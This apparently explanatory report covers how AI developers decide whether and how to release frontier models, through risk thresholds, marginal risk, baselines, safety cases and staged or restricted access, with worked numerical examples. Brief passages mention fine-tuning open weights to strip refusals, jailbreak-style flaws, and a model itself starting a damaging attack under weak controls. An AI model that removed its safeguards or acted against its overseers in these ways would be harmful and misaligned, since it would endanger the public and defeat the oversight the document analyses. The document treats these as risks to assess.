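Companies still have to judge the risk, but they do so later. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two thresholds that its members apply in sequence. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. People can accept either wording and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

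Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first set a risk threshold, use it to work out a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold to make decisions. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. Its analysts estimate that 20 groups attempt one each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The existing risk is then about 2 in 10,000 a year. If the model multiplies each group's chance by *m*, it adds 2(*m* − 1) in 10,000, so *m* must not exceed 1.5. The company could therefore set its capability threshold at a 50 per cent increase in an attacker's chance of success.

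The result depends heavily on estimates that nobody can make with confidence. If 200 groups try each year instead of 20, the limit on *m* falls from 1.5 to 1.05. Even the limit of 1.5 is hard to test. Hong and colleagues' trial put the multiplier for a typical laboratory task between 0.74 and 2.62, so it could not show whether mid-2025 models stayed below 1.5, even if one laboratory task were a good stand-in for a whole attack. The calculation is still worth doing because critics can challenge the figure of 20 groups much more easily than the word "sufficiently".

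### Expected harm and the size of a disaster

A risk threshold has to cover harms of very different sizes. The simplest way to compare them is by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths both give one expected death. Someone who cares only about expected harm would treat these risks the same, but Koessler and colleagues note that some regulators are more averse to the larger disaster.

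One reason for this aversion is that a very large disaster can overwhelm the hospitals, supply chains and governments that survivors need. But a death in a small accident is just as bad for the victim, and a regulator that spends most of its money on preventing rare disasters may save fewer people.

Uncertainty about the estimates is another reason to worry more about the larger disaster, especially with AI. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysts have misunderstood the danger and that the true probability is 1 in 1,000. This possibility raises a 1 in 10,000 estimate by only about 9 per cent, but it multiplies a 1 in a million estimate by about 11, so the two risks no longer have the same expected harm. Nobody has a track record of estimating the probability of AI disasters, so a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake is probably optimistic.

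Regulators can express this aversion by limiting how often accidents of each size may happen. A Dutch rule for hazardous industrial sites sets the yearly limit for accidents that kill at least *N* people at 1 in 1,000 divided by *N*². The table compares it with a limit that falls only in proportion to the number of deaths:

| Deaths in one accident | Limit in proportion to 1/*N* | Dutch limit, in proportion to 1/*N*² |
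|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| At least 100 | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

If a regulator accepted at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, then under the 1/*N*² rule it would accept at most a 1 in 100 million chance of a million deaths. The 1 in a million chance in the example would be 100 times that limit.

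A risk limit alone gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it meets the limit. British regulators therefore also require companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A nuclear operator whose risk falls between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels must keep making improvements. The Court of Appeal held in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that an employer may skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

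Suppose better vetting of customers would cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion attack from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, preventing $2 million of expected damage a year. A developer would have to adopt the vetting if it cost $1 million a year, and probably also if it cost $3 million, because a cost slightly above the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. It could refuse if the vetting cost $100 million a year. The cost would include what honest customers lose while they wait for approval, and people may value that loss very differently.

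ALARP also becomes more demanding as precautions get cheaper, so a release that met the standard in January may fail it in July. But it relies on comparing costs with benefits, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is great or harms are hard to price. They mention an alternative from climate planning, robust decision making, in which analysts test each option against many possible futures. A developer might find that a public launch works best if criminals are slow to exploit the model but is disastrous if they are quick, while six months of vetted access works tolerably well in both cases. It could then choose vetted access without settling how likely each case is. Planners have hardly tried this method on frontier AI, however.

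### Marginal risk

A criminal who cannot get one model may use another, or a search engine. The risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible is called its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as the right measure for models with open weights, because critics had often shown that an open model could help with something harmful without checking whether criminals could already do it as easily. The paper sets out six steps, which are easiest to follow with an example such as fraudulent emails:

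1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Criminals might use the model to impersonate a small company's suppliers and request payment.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals already send such emails, and some companies pay.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' checks on new payees.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Researchers could compare how many people are deceived by emails written with the open model, with a closed model and by hand.
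5. Assess how easily people can defend against the added risk. If the emails are more convincing but still ask for payment to a new account, the banks' checks should still work.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly criminals will learn to use the model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse hadn't done enough to establish marginal risk. In their own provisional assessments, they found little evidence that open models had added to the risk of automated attacks on software, partly because defenders can use the same tools, but they judged the added risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent to be substantial. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

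Koessler and colleagues want companies to state marginal risk in absolute terms because a percentage on its own can mislead. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Sharks kill about six people a year worldwide, so a 5 per cent rise would mean one more death roughly every three years.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny an open model needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would face only light measures. This saves effort on models that are unlikely to add much risk, but it assumes that criminals can already use a closed model's full abilities. If the closed model's safeguards work,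 criminals can use only some of those abilities, and an equally capable open model would give them the rest.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of a language model called gpt-oss. Users could fine-tune it to remove its refusals, so testing only OpenAI's version would have missed the main danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, OpenAI's researchers simulated a capable attacker. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and trained it separately on hacking challenges.

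The altered model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level OpenAI classified as "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss slightly increased the biology capabilities available but didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with o3 showed that gpt-oss stayed below a capability threshold. It provides little evidence about marginal risk, because the public could use o3 only with its safeguards in place. The relevant comparison for marginal risk is with other open models, because people could already download those and remove their safeguards too.

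The study's method suits any developer that plans to publish weights, because it tests what the developer is actually releasing. But its "worst-case" result reflects only what one expert team could achieve with the techniques of mid-2025. Attackers can apply later training methods and tools to the same weights, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cautions that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm the model could cause afterwards. The study also leaves open how many slight increases in risk are acceptable from one developer or from the whole industry.

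### How small additions accumulate

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 per cent, and developers may release any model that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. The first release could raise the chance to 1.1 per cent and the second to 1.21 per cent. If every release adds the maximum, the chance will be about 2.6 per cent after ten releases and almost 11 per cent after 25, even though every developer has obeyed the rule.

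The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Ziosi and colleagues cite Alaga and Chen (2025), who compare it to the story of the frog that doesn't notice slowly heated water becoming dangerous.

The example assumes that every release uses its full allowance and that nothing reduces the risk. In practice, many models give criminals almost no help beyond what earlier ones gave. Defences also improve, and if they cut the risk by about 9 per cent between releases, it stays level. So judging releases by marginal risk doesn't inevitably lead to disaster, but a rule based only on each addition gives nobody a reason to check whether defences are keeping up.

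European transport regulators have a similar-sounding rule, known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. The rule works well for railways because new signals usually replace old ones. But a new AI model adds to the models already in use, especially when their weights are public, so total risk can rise even if no model is more dangerous than the last.

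One reply to the objection is to measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023, so that each release doesn't raise the limit for the next. If the 2023 risk was 1 per cent and the limit is 10 per cent above that, a developer could not release a model that would raise the risk to 1.5 per cent, even if a rival's model had already done so. But ten models that each help a different kind of attacker could add 0.1 percentage points each, which is within the limit, and together they would double the risk.

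A cap on the total risk would prevent this, because it covers all the models together. The difficulty is deciding who may use the remaining allowance. If developers claim it in order of release, they have a strong reason to hurry. A government that allocated it would also be deciding which companies can compete. Someone would also have to estimate the total risk, which is even harder than estimating one model's contribution. Nuclear regulators can set a limit per plant partly because they know how many plants there are, but nobody knows how many frontier models developers will release in the next three years.

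### Fixed and moving baselines

The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Companies may also be unable to keep to it without common standards, and it doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. A moving baseline adapts to such changes but allows risk to creep up, and one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone.

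The Forum's members had chosen different baselines by the time it compared them. The table follows its account, which predates Anthropic's rewriting of its policy in February 2026:

| Company | What it compared a model with | What it could do if rivals were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The world of 2023, when assessing a model before safeguards | Reconsider its required safeguards, but stay more cautious than the rival |
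| OpenAI | Rivals' released systems, in some cases | Adjust its safeguards, if it confirmed that this did not meaningfully increase overall risk, announced it publicly and stayed more protective than the rival |
| Google | Other widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | Make its adoption of the protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Microsoft | Tools and information already available, including open-weight models | None described |
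| Meta | What people could achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models | None described |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | None described |

The conditions that OpenAI and Anthropic attached prevent a developer from simply copying a reckless rival, but they still allow a gradual decline in caution, since two developers could each stay slightly more cautious than the least cautious company on the market while that company became more reckless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for risk tolerance after the company formally accepted small increases in risk relative to competitors as a justification for deployment.

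The baseline is hardest to choose when a developer takes account of models that rivals have not yet released. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They also find it unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own models or only those of its competitors. If it includes the company's own, a developer could cite its earlier release of a risky model as a reason to release another.

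Fixed and moving baselines are useful for different questions, and people need both. A developer deciding alone has to know whether withholding its model would make anyone safer, which depends on what else is available today. A government or a group of developers also has to know whether total risk has become too high, and for that it needs a limit that doesn't rise with each release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise safeguards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to match them. That would slow a race to the bottom, but it wouldn't limit total risk, because the norm may be too weak.

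### How a safety case leads to a verdict

A developer that has chosen a limit and a baseline still has to argue from evidence that the model is within the limit. It can do this with a safety case, in which it states one main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments a developer can use. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. If the model is too capable for that argument, the developer can argue that the controls on the model would prevent a catastrophe, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one.

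Suppose a developer wants to give 50 vetted companies access to a model with strong hacking skills for six months. Its main claim is that this adds at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack costing $10 billion. The attack could come from a thief who steals access, an employee who misuses the model or the model itself. The developer might claim that theft adds at most 4 in 100,000 to the chance, and that employee misuse and the model itself add at most 3 in 100,000 each, for a total of 1 in 10,000. Reviewers can then examine the evidence for each figure, such as a test of the login system or the records of a monitoring team.

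The numbers also show when a kind of evidence cannot support a claim. If the companies give the model 10,000 long tasks, the chance that it starts such an attack in any one task must be below about 3 in a billion. To show this by testing alone, the developer would need a billion trials without an attack, according to the rule of three. It would have to add another argument, such as that the model has no connection to the systems it could damage, or admit that the claim rests on expert judgement.

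A safety case can also omit a route to harm. A case about OpenAI's customers would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. The developer also writes the case to reach a conclusion it already wants, so it may look mainly for evidence in favour. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the danger that caused the fire. A release decision therefore needs reviewers who try to prove the case wrong and have enough access to find any errors.

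### What the EU code asks companies to state

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires something close to this from companies that sign its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

A signatory must explain in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. It may also use estimates of risk. It must describe the safeguards each tier calls for and leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or the safeguards work less well than expected. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, or take other suitable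 measures, until the risk is acceptable.

Before putting a model on the market, the company must also report why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions its reasons would no longer hold. For example, it might write that they would no longer hold if someone published a general way around its safeguards. Stating these conditions is particularly useful for a release decision, because everyone then knows in advance what should lead to the decision being reconsidered.

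The code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Two signatories could get the same test results for the same model, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply if they justified their criteria. The public may also see only a summary of a company's safety framework. OpenAI, for example, publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a summary of the framework it maintains under the code, covering cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

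*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies' published frameworks in December 2025. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. The assessment also criticised Google DeepMind for judging risk "holistically" without giving a method. A reader of such a framework may learn which dangers a company worries about but not what result would make it withhold a model.

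### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In September 2026, OpenAI asked governments to establish shared "safety bars" for when and how AI development should slow or stop. It said developers should meet these bars even if that slowed the growth of capabilities. In November, it proposed its own version of common limits in two essays.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the first on 22 November. He wanted developers to commit to staying within a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he thought AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that these might outpace advances in safety.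 He also asked developers to agree on how to test the safety cases for such models by the time anyone first uses them.

Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Researchers often report its logarithm, log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A better predictor scores lower. Pachocki expected new transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know what they would be. The measure is attractive because a developer can use it to track general progress without guessing which dangerous skill to test for.

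But two companies can get different scores for equally good predictions. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's negative log probabilities add up to 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,400 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.71, which is still above Pachocki's range. If the other divides it into 1,750 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.57, and it appears to be well below the range.

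Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters in the passage, if everyone uses the same text and nobody has trained a model on it. Davidmanheim acknowledges that Pachocki also mentioned "other measurements", which leaves room for a correction. Perplexity also misses some of what makes a model dangerous, which is a harder problem. It doesn't change when a user gives the model better tools or a larger computing budget, but the Zero Energy runs suggest that the budget can determine whether an attack succeeds.

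The second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, followed on 30 November under the names of its chief executive Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company itself. It proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits would apply to developing models as well as releasing them, so they could cover models that a company uses only internally.

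OpenAI gave two reasons for such limits. First, people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, meaning one that pursues the goals people intend, if they could not understand it. Second, shared standards would keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones. That loss of ground is the main weakness of a fixed baseline that one company adopts alone.

The essay gives no numerical limit and no test for when safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't say who would verify the results or what would happen to a developer that ignored them. OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will require some judgement, and Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Without those details, two developers could endorse the proposal but disagree about whether either had reached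 the first limit.

It is also unclear whether the baseline should be people with or without AI assistance. If people become more capable mainly by using AI, a limit set relative to their abilities could rise with each new model. Developers could avoid this by measuring people without AI assistance, but those who think assistance makes oversight possible would object. Engineers can measure both groups, but they cannot determine which one the limit should refer to.

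## Choosing between internal use, restricted access, public access and open weights

The risk of releasing a model depends on the form of access, so a developer can't decide whether to release it from a limit on acceptable risk alone. The risk from a model that finds software flaws may be well within the limit when 50 security teams use it on the developer's servers, but many times the limit when anyone can download the weights. If one form of access is too risky, the developer can consider another before deciding not to release the model.

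### The ladder of access

Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, described six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The table shows what each level means for users and the developer.

| Form of access | What users can do | What the developer can monitor | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, unless they work for the company | All use, if it keeps and checks the records | Yes |
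| Gradual or staged | Use a weaker version, or wait while a small group goes first | Depends on the form each group gets | Yes, unless a stage includes the weights |
| Hosted | Type requests into a website or app that the developer runs | Requests and answers | Yes |
| API | Build the model into their own products and sometimes fine-tune it | Requests and answers, but not what the product does with them | Yes, though customers' products may stop working |
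| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights on their own machines | Almost nothing | No |
| Fully open | Also study the training data and code, and try to reproduce the model | Almost nothing | No |

Some steps give up much more control than others. A developer that moves from a website to an API can no longer see some uses but can still cut off a customer. One that moves from an API to a download permanently loses the ability to do either. Staged access, unlike the other five levels, describes a sequence of events. For example, a developer can start with a few API customers, admit everyone a month later and publish the weights after a year.

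Solaiman pointed out that closed models give the developer the most control over risk, while open ones give outsiders the best chance to audit them. The difference matters to researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worries about losing access to Chinese models, many of which researchers can download and modify, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

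A "yes" in the last column has limits, because customers keep the answers they have already received. Some collect these answers in bulk to train their own model, a practice called distillation. CNA reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts at this.

### Matching the form of access to the user

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued for options between internal use and open weights. AI researchers had mostly debated whether to publish their models, as if a model were only information. Shevlane argued that a model is also a tool, which people can use without having a copy. Under structured access, the developer usually runs the model on its own servers, restricts what people can do with it, and prevents them from removing the restrictions by modifying the model or working out how it was built. This keeps many of the benefits of a release, but it also lets the developer set the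 rules for everyone else. Shevlane's argument doesn't settle who should get which kind of access.

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, proposed a method for deciding who should get which kind of access to a model. They found that companies' access decisions were often ad hoc, opaque and based on little evidence. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed want each company to publish a "responsible access policy" and fill in a grid of user groups and types of access. The rows are governments and their AI institutes, trusted auditors and partners, researchers, and the public. The columns are a chat window, an ordinary API, an API that allows fine-tuning, and the weights. For each of the 16 cells, the company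 records whether there is strong evidence that access would be safe and highly beneficial, whether more research is needed, or whether the risks may outweigh the benefits.

To fill in a cell, the company has to test the model in that form and judge the skill, time and resources of that group. It should also commit in advance to conditions for granting and revoking access. If the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest letting the group use a closely monitored API for a while. They also consider the harms of too little access, which can delay safety research, leave good uses undiscovered and concentrate power over AI.

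The grid's rows are separate options for an API, but not for weights, which recipients can leak. Suppose a developer gives the weights to 500 approved researchers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them. The chance that nobody leaks them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so the developer has in effect published the weights. With 50 researchers, the chance of a leak is still about 39 per cent. Meta's LLaMA weights became public through such a leak in 2023. A developer can avoid this risk by letting outsiders study the weights on its own computers.

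Özcan and colleagues apply a similar idea to open weights. Their scheme has tiers, so a weak model could be free to download while a stronger one is available only through an API. They argue that a single rule for all open models would make little sense because, among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some are about 400 times larger than others. They also doubt that licences can replace technical control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes. The scheme needs common standards. None existed when they wrote in July 2025, so one company could freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

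### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, in stages during 2019. When it announced the model in February, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each published version, so OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by who could use it.

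Other researchers had reproduced the full GPT-2 model by August 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought at the time that the staged release wasn't very useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. For some years it didn't seem to, as OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API and ChatGPT as a public product, and companies came to assume they could responsibly release a model once they had tested it and added safeguards.

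### The restricted launches of 2026

Anthropic began giving Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April 2026. It would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By early June, more than 200 companies and governments had access.

On 9 June, Anthropic divided the next version into two products, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which passes some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users of Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also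 go to the older model.

Even a very good filter will block some innocent requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of innocent ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. Roughly 99 per cent of the blocked requests are therefore innocent, and many of them will come from the defenders who most need the model. A second product can give vetted users access without the filter. It also means that a vetted user who turns out to be a criminal faces fewer obstacles, and that anyone who gets past Fable 5's filter may reach abilities close to those of Mythos 5.

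OpenAI already had a similar system, which gave vetted security researchers a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. In June it released GPT-5.6 in stages at the White House's request, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September and was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI planned a broad release but initially limited the most powerful cyber functions to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

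GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November as a separate product for security work. OpenAI first gave it to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised work such as testing a client's defences by attacking them. It planned to give the tier's other approved customers access over the following weeks, and gave them all the older GPT-5.6 Cyber in the meantime. According to CNA, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed fixes.

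| Launch | What the public got | What vetted users got |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Nothing | The whole model |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Fable 5, with an older model for risky requests | Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | The model without its strongest cyber functions | Those functions as well |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Nothing | A model specialised for security work |

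The companies also have a commercial reason for these arrangements. Axios points out that selective access lets them earn money from abilities they would otherwise have to withhold.

### When a staged release pays

A developer can use a calculation to decide whether to release a model to a small group first. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model has a serious flaw, such as a simple way round its safeguards. Releasing the flawed model to the whole public would cause 1,000 units of harm. The developer could instead give the model to 2 per cent of users for six weeks, with a loss of 2 units for each week that everyone else waits.

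If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, the average harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units.

If it stages the release, it pays 6 × 2 = 12 units for the delay in every case. Let *d* be the probability that the first group's use reveals the flaw, if there is one. The developer then repairs it, and only the first group suffers, which costs 2 per cent of 1,000, or 20 units. If nobody notices the flaw, the full release follows and the harm is 1,000 units. The average cost is

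12 + 0.05 × [20*d* + 1,000(1 − *d*)] = 62 − 49*d*

Staging is better when 62 − 49*d* is less than 50, so *d* must be greater than 12/49, or about 24 per cent. In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw, *H* the harm at full release, *C* the cost of the delay and *f* the first group's share of users, staging pays when

*d* > *C* / [*pH*(1 − *f*)]

The answer changes a great deal with the estimate of harm:

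| Harm at full release | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 200 units | Staging never pays |
| 250 units | 98% |
| 500 units | 49% |
| 1,000 units | 24% |
| 2,000 units | 12% |
| 10,000 units | 2.4% |

The table also shows that the value of a preview depends on the form of the full release. If the developer would notice the flaw soon after a public API launch and withdraw the model after a fifth of the harm had happened, the harm is 200 units and a preview isn't worth the delay. If the developer instead plans to publish the model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, so the harm stays at 1,000 units and a preview is worth the delay at any detection rate above 24 per cent.

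The same method helps with the length of the preview. Suppose the first group has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in any week, if nobody has noticed it before. Detection is worth 49 units on average, so the first week is worth 4.9 units and each later week a tenth less than the one before. Each week of preview also means a loss of 2 units. The ninth week is worth 2.1 units and the tenth only 1.9, so the developer should stop after nine weeks. If the weekly chance is 50 per cent, it should stop after four weeks, because the group will probably have found the flaw by then. If the chance is only 4 per cent, even the first week is worth less than that loss.

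Some of these inputs are much easier to establish than others. The developer chooses the length of the preview and the size of the first group. It can use earlier launches to estimate the revenue it would lose, but the figure of 2 units a week should also include what hospitals, researchers and defenders lose while they wait, and people will disagree about that. Tests can put an upper limit on the chance of the kinds of flaw that someone thought to test for, but nobody can measure the chance of other kinds. The harm is the most disputed figure, because it depends on what attackers would do and on how to compare a leaked medical record with a stolen pension.

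A developer can partly measure the probability of detection, *d*. It can check how many of the serious flaws in its earlier models were found during a preview, or plant a few harmless faults and count how many the first group reports. But the result applies only to flaws that the first group would run into, and vetted users rarely behave like fraudsters. If *d* is 5 per cent for the flaws that a fraudster would exploit, staging is worthwhile only when the harm exceeds about 4,900 units. A developer worried about fraudsters would do better to add hired attackers to the first group than to extend the preview.

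The calculation also depends on whose losses count. A developer bears most of the cost of a delay, but much of the harm from a release falls on people who never dealt with the company. If lawsuits and lost customers make the developer pay for a tenth of the harm, it faces a loss of 100 units instead of 1,000. Staging is then never worthwhile for the developer, even if everyone in the company is honest about the numbers.

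### A head start for defenders

One benefit of staging a release is the chance to find flaws in the model. The restricted launches of 2026 had another purpose: to let defenders fix their own software before attackers could use the same model. This can work even if the model has no hidden flaws.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models early access for defenders as a game. A developer first decides how long to give a new model to defenders alone. A defender and an attacker then race to deal with the same software flaws in one-week rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it, while the defender has to find it, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait for customers to install it, which takes about nine weeks. Attackers can also learn about a flaw by studying its repair, then attack customers who haven't installed the repair yet.

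Each step has a weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model in use. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, an attacker who knows of a flaw has a 14 per cent chance each week of building an exploit, compared with 26 per cent with Mythos Preview. A step with a weekly chance *k* takes 1/*k* weeks on average, and shipping a repair takes one week. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these averages, leaving aside attackers who learn from the repair:

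| Who has which model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | After 11.7 weeks | After 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | After 7.1 weeks | After 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | After 11.7 weeks | After 10.2 weeks |

If neither side gets the better model, the attacker is about 1.5 weeks ahead. Giving it to both speeds up the attacker more than the defender, so the lead grows to about 3 weeks. The defender ships first only in the last row. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit when their abilities improve relative to attackers' and hardly at all when both improve together. In the full game with two flaws, the developer's best choice is to give defenders the model 24 weeks early, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with a public release.

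The 24-week figure is too uncertain to plan a launch around. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is about 12 weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results while playing a panel of five imaginary security experts. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value from the range in which the decision isn't obvious. They say they identified a strategy, not a precise duration. The preference for a head start is better supported, since a head start was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations for each new model they studied.

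Even that result assumes that every defender has the new model and no attacker does. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public launch, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. But a company outside the 200 partners that writes its own software was still in the first row of the table. And if a rival had released a similar model in May, attackers would have caught up however long Anthropic waited.

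Anthropic's actual head start was nine weeks, from the launch of Mythos Preview to the launch of Fable 5 in June. Part of it remained after that because Fable 5's filter still kept ordinary users away from the riskiest abilities, and a filter can extend a head start for as long as it works.

### Rivals and buyers in the calculation

How much a developer loses by waiting to release a model depends partly on its rivals' plans, which it usually doesn't know. *An adversarial risk analysis framework for software release decision support* (Soyer, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method to help a developer decide when to release an AI system under this uncertainty. The method takes into account uncertainty about the system's faults, the various costs and the presence of competitors. Adversarial risk analysis is used to advise only one party and treats the others' actions as uncertain, whereas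 ordinary game theory tends to assume that all parties know each other's goals.

Arce, Das and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Supporting product launching decisions with adversarial risk analysis*, extend the approach to several competitors and many buyers, and show how it works:

1. The developer lists its own options, such as launching in March or in May, at a given price and quality.
2. It guesses a rival's costs and preferences, works out the rival's best launch under that guess, and repeats this with many different guesses. The results form a probability distribution over what the rival will do.
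3. It does the same for buyers, who see prices and dates exactly but have only a rough idea of quality. The share of simulations in which a buyer picks the developer's product is the chance of a sale.
4. It calculates the average value of each option to itself and chooses the best.

Simulating rivals' launches gives a better estimate of the loss from delay than assuming a fixed 2 units a week. Suppose the simulations give a 40 per cent chance that a rival launches during the six-week preview, and that this would lose the developer another 20 units. The expected loss from the delay rises from 12 to 20 units, so the preview is worthwhile only if its chance of detecting a flaw is at least 41 per cent, rather than 24 per cent.

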